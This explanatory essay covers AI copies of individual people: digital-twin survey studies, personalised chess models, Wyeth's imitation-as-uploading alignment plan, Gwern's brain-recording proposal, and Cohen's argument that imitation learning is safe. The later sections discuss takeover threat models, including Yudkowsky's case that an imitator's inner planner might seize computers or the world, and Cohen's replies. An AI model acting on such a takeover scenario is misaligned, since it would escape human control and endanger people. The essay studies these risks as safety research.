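If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. This measure is generous because even a random answer is seldom at the wrong end of the scale. Peng and colleagues therefore also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers for each outcome. The correlation is high only if people who gave high answers have twins who answered higher than the twins of people who gave low answers.

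| What the language model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Twins given hundreds of answers about a person's character and abilities were not significantly more accurate than twins given 14 demographic facts. The answers did raise the correlation between the twins' responses and those of the people they imitated, but only to 0.197, about the same as the correlation between height and intelligence.

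Park and colleagues had reported much higher correlations in 2024, but they compared each person with her copy across many questions. If everyone rates honesty near 7 and traffic jams near 1, a model that always gives the average rating for each item would have a correlation close to 1 with each person, although it can't tell any two of them apart. Peng and colleagues compared across people instead, which would give the same model a correlation of 0.

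The twins may have come close to the limit of what can be predicted from the files. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional statistical model for each outcome, using the files and other participants' answers to the question being predicted. This model matched the twins when trained on about 180 participants, and with 650 its correlation was still below 0.29. Switching to other language models, including GPT-5, or training GPT-4.1 further on the earlier survey data didn't give better results overall than GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off. So 500 answers may contain little information about how people differ on a new subject, whichever model is used.

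The twins' mistakes were also systematic. Their answers varied less than people's and relied on stereotypes. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* gives the example of a twin that answers like an average woman instead of a specific one. Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. They were also more likely than the people they copied to say that others are fair and can be trusted, and to accept algorithms that select job applicants.

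The remaining distortion is that twins are too rational and know too much. On questions with an objectively correct answer, they tended to know it whether or not the person did. They also resisted some common biases, but not always. For example, people tend to keep a preselected option, which psychologists call the default effect. The twins showed a strong default effect in a classic published experiment but none in a newly designed one. Peng and colleagues think the language model had probably read about the classic experiment. If so, the effect came from the model's knowledge of psychology, and testing twins with famous experiments makes them look more human than they are.

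The 2026 revision by Park and colleagues is more encouraging about some of these distortions. Across the eight they measured, copies given both interviews and surveys had a median of 53.5% less distortion than copies given only demographic facts, but overly rational play in the economic games did not decline. Training an open language model on other participants' files and their answers to the same questions raised its accuracy on the General Social Survey from 69.0% to 75.2% and reduced most distortions further. That model learned from everybody except the people it had to predict, so it is not a trained copy of any one person.

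The two groups' results conflict less than their titles suggest. Park's copies did well on opinions close to what people had talked about, and badly on choices with money at stake. Peng's twins faced new material in nearly every study. On this evidence, a prompted copy answers like the person when it has more or less been told the answer, and otherwise tends towards a generic, well-informed person. *InterviewSim* (2026) describes another test of the easier kind, which compares copies' replies with answers held back from public interviews.

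### Copies of chess players

Training a copy of one person takes a long record of that person's actions, which online chess provides. In 2022 Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues took Maia, a network that predicts the moves human players make, even when those aren't the best moves, and trained it further on the games of one player at a time. The personal versions predicted their own players' moves significantly better than the original Maia. They could also help identify an unnamed player from a set of games, because each player's version predicts that player's moves best.

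Unlike a prompted twin, such a model has weights that depend on the person, and it learned from what he did rather than from what he said about himself. Most of its ability still comes from other players, much as most of Centaur's comes from Llama. The task is also unusually well suited to imitation, because the board shows nearly everything relevant to the choice, there are few possible moves, and a keen player leaves a record of thousands of decisions. By contrast, someone deciding whether to forgive a friend draws on years of memories that nobody has recorded.

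Predicting a player's moves and recognising his style are matches in behaviour. They don't show that the network considers the same continuations as he does, or that it would still play like him after he had a sleepless night.

### A plan to learn a whole person

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Cole Wyeth proposed a far more ambitious kind of copy in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*. An upload, or emulation, is a simulation of a particular person's brain, made from a detailed scan. Wyeth thinks that most uploads would care at least a little about their originals, so he considers copying the user a promising way to make an AI that is more capable than the user and still on her side. Since nobody can scan a human brain in enough detail, he wants a network to learn the person gradually by predicting what she does.

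If the network learned to simulate the person's brain, it should behave like her in new situations as well as familiar ones, because she uses the same brain in both. But it is hard to ensure that training produces a simulation rather than some other good predictor. Yudkowsky argues that predicting a person can take more ability than being one, which suggests that training may favour the other predictor. Wyeth accepts this argument and restates it in terms of the amount of computation required.

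A simulation of a process that involves chance produces one possible outcome each time it runs, but the training loss depends on the probability the network gave to the action the person took. In each run of a perfect simulation of the driver who brakes at seven amber lights in ten, he either brakes or drives on. It takes about 100 runs to estimate the 0.7 probability of braking to within roughly five percentage points.

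A person's brain state makes the problem harder, because it affects what she does and an ordinary record leaves it out. If z stands for the brain state, the probability that the network has to give is

π(a | s) = Σ P(a | s, z) · P(z | s)

where the sum runs over all the states she might be in. A simulator would have to run many times for many different states, and throw away the runs that conflict with what she has already done. Something that finds the answer more cheaply will get a lower loss for the same effort. It may be a reasoner cleverer than she is, and there is no guarantee that it will go on predicting her correctly in new situations.

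The difference in computation disappears if the agent is deterministic, meaning that its state and situation allow only one action. A single simulation run then produces that action, which has probability 1. Wyeth suggests approximating this condition for a person by giving the network recordings of her brain, and perhaps other measurements of her body, along with the situation. If the recordings reveal at which amber lights she will brake, the correct probabilities are all near 0 or 1, so one run is enough and a cleverer predictor would have no advantage.

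However, the recordings may make the task too easy. A recording from a twentieth of a second before the driver's foot moves probably contains the command to the leg. A network can then predict braking by recognising that command, without simulating anything that led up to it. Like the dashboard lamp, the command predicts braking almost perfectly because she has already decided to brake, so a network that relies on it has learned nothing about how she decides.

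To prevent this, Wyeth would use progressively older recordings during training. Five seconds before the driver brakes, the pedestrian may not yet be in view, in which case a recording from that moment contains no command to brake. The network then has to work out how the driver's brain would get from that earlier state to pressing the brake pedal, given what she has seen since.

But older recordings also determine less of what she does, so a clever predictor gradually regains its advantage. The plan therefore needs some range of ages in which a simulation takes fewer resources than either alternative, and nobody has shown that there is one. What the network learns early on also matters, because a network that spends the first part of its training recognising commands has no simulation to extend when the commands disappear. Wyeth hopes that a better mathematical theory of how networks generalise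 will help with this, and that the method won't have to be perfect at the first attempt.

Wyeth added a further caveat at the top of the post about what he calls the biggest obstacle. The inputs must cover everything outside the person that affects her next action, so that the network never has to predict the outside world. Suppose a passenger shouts a warning after the recording ends. To predict that the driver will brake, the network would have to predict the shout, and therefore what the passenger has noticed. More intelligence always helps with predicting the world, so training would again produce the clever predictor. Older recordings also make this problem worse, since the inputs then have to cover a longer stretch of events. Wyeth thinks the learning would have to take place in a very carefully constructed environment, and doesn't know how hard that would be.

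Wyeth also insists on starting from an untrained network, because a large language model might begin with abilities that the person lacks. When a commenter reported surprisingly good copies of people made with very long prompts, he replied that further training of a language model was unlikely to produce a copy that generalises properly, and that prompting was worse. The digital twins' excessive knowledge supports him, at least on prompting.

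One commenter pointed out that machine learning has long struggled with situations unlike the training data, and said he had heard of little progress. Wyeth answered that networks were quickly getting better at this and that researchers were beginning to understand why. Another commenter noted that the person's brain state keeps changing while researchers collect the data, which makes it hard to keep a copy up to date. He suggested letting an AI learn about the world in general, including her, and then extracting its model of her. Wyeth thinks that would be technically harder than imitation.

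Most of the plan is conjecture:

| What the plan needs | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Recordings that nearly determine a person's next action | Wyeth cites none. Aldarondo's team recorded 843 cells in the motor cortex of three rats, and a human brain has tens of billions of cells |
| A network that learns to simulate the brain once prediction is easy enough | An argument about the cost of computation, but no experiment |
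| Older recordings that remove the shortcut | Indirect. Hiding the dashboard lamp removes a shortcut, but in a much simpler case |
| Inputs that cover the whole outside world | Chess comes close, but ordinary life doesn't |
| A copy that goes on learning as the person does | Disputed. Byrnes doubts that imitation can provide this if the weights stay fixed |

Wyeth expects even a perfect upload to gradually become different from the person it came from, since the two would have different experiences. He thinks the upload would have to keep studying that person just to remember exactly what she wants.

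### Brain recordings as something to imitate

The pseudonymous writer Gwern had proposed training networks on brain recordings in 2018, in *WBE and DRL* (whole brain emulation and deep reinforcement learning). Gwern mainly wants the network to imitate the recordings themselves, whereas in Wyeth's plan they are inputs that help to predict an action, so the loss doesn't directly reward the network for working as the brain does.

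For instance, researchers could show many people the same pictures while recording their brain activity, then train a network to respond to the pictures with similar patterns of activity. After each person, they would slightly adjust a shared set of starting weights so that the network could adapt quickly to anybody new. Records of where people look would also help. A driver's eye movements show which parts of the scene matter, so a network that learns to predict them doesn't have to infer this from the driver's use of the pedals alone, and might learn to ignore irrelevant details such as the dashboard lamp.

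Gwern lists about two dozen early studies of this kind, including attempts to classify music better using electrical recordings from listeners' scalps. He was surprised that such methods worked at all, and suspected that simpler ones usually worked better. Later results fit the general idea. Muttenthaler's and Linsley's image networks became more like people or monkeys after training on human data other than labels. Knockout training showed that facts about a fly's brain can determine which unit does what, although those facts came from silencing cells, not from recording normal activity.

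Like the braking network wired to the lamp, a network trained to match brain recordings can get a high similarity score without using the same steps as the brain.

Gwern's aim also differed from Wyeth's. He wanted to build more capable AI by capturing what human brains have in common, and he explicitly did not want to copy anyone in particular. His approach could still serve as the first stage of copying a particular person, just as each chess model first imitated players in general and then learned one player's habits.

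### Whether a strong imitator would stay human-like

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Michael Cohen, then at the University of Oxford, reaches a similarly hopeful conclusion with a shorter argument. He argues that an advanced network trained to imitate people very probably would not kill everyone. An advanced imitator should imitate well, and no human has ever seized control of the world and wiped out everybody else, so a network that did this would be imitating people very badly.

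Much of the essay answers arguments that such a network would turn into something inhuman. One, which Cohen attributes to Krueger, is that "achieve this goal" is often a simpler idea than "achieve this goal as a person would". If some recorded actions happen to be the best possible ones, the network may conclude that in such cases it should find the best possible action, however inhuman. Cohen replies that the network has to explain the whole record, and that it is simpler to suppose people always act like people than to suppose they do so nearly everywhere but act like perfect planners in a few special situations. Also, nobody in the record has ever seized the world's resources to make sure of finishing a task.

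Yudkowsky argues that a network that can simulate human planning must contain a planner, which might discover that taking over the world serves its goals. Cohen answers that imitating people requires only human planning, which is unambitious and a bit lazy. He adds that working out a plan is different from carrying it out. If part of the network plans a flight to the moon using emails and a large bank account, the result is a list of emails in a computer's memory, which has no effect unless something sends them.

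In an older argument, Yudkowsky says that a predictor may have to decide what to calculate next in order to predict well, and that whatever makes those decisions might learn to pursue better predictions by any means, including seizing more computers. Cohen accepts that the predictor may learn a great deal about the Earth, since it has to predict people who live there. But during training its decisions affect only its own calculations, so it needs to know how they affect those calculations, not how they might affect the Earth. He expects learning to favour the simpler model that leaves out effects on the Earth.

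These replies reasonably answer particular stories about how an imitator might go wrong. The main argument is a weaker guide to whether a copy will generalise as a person does, because it assumes that a network that imitates well in recorded situations will also imitate well in unrecorded ones. The copy that follows the dashboard lamp is a counterexample. Cohen could reply that a more advanced learner would not follow the lamp. That may be true, but it is a claim about how networks generalise, and showing that a bad imitation is inaccurate can't establish it.

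Current copies also differ from people in roughly the way Krueger worries about. Centaur sometimes repeated 256 digits without a mistake, and digital twins knew answers that their originals did not. Neither result is a fair test of Cohen's claim, because both systems rely on language models that had already learned from far more than the actions to be copied. Doing too well on a memory test is also very different from seizing power. But the results do show that training or prompting a capable network to act like a person doesn't by itself give it the person's limits.

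Wyeth, who also hopes to make imitation safe, suspects that imitation with very large networks is not safe by default. He notes that Cohen and colleagues were more pessimistic about generalisation in a later paper. He claims only that some safe method of learning a person by imitation should exist.
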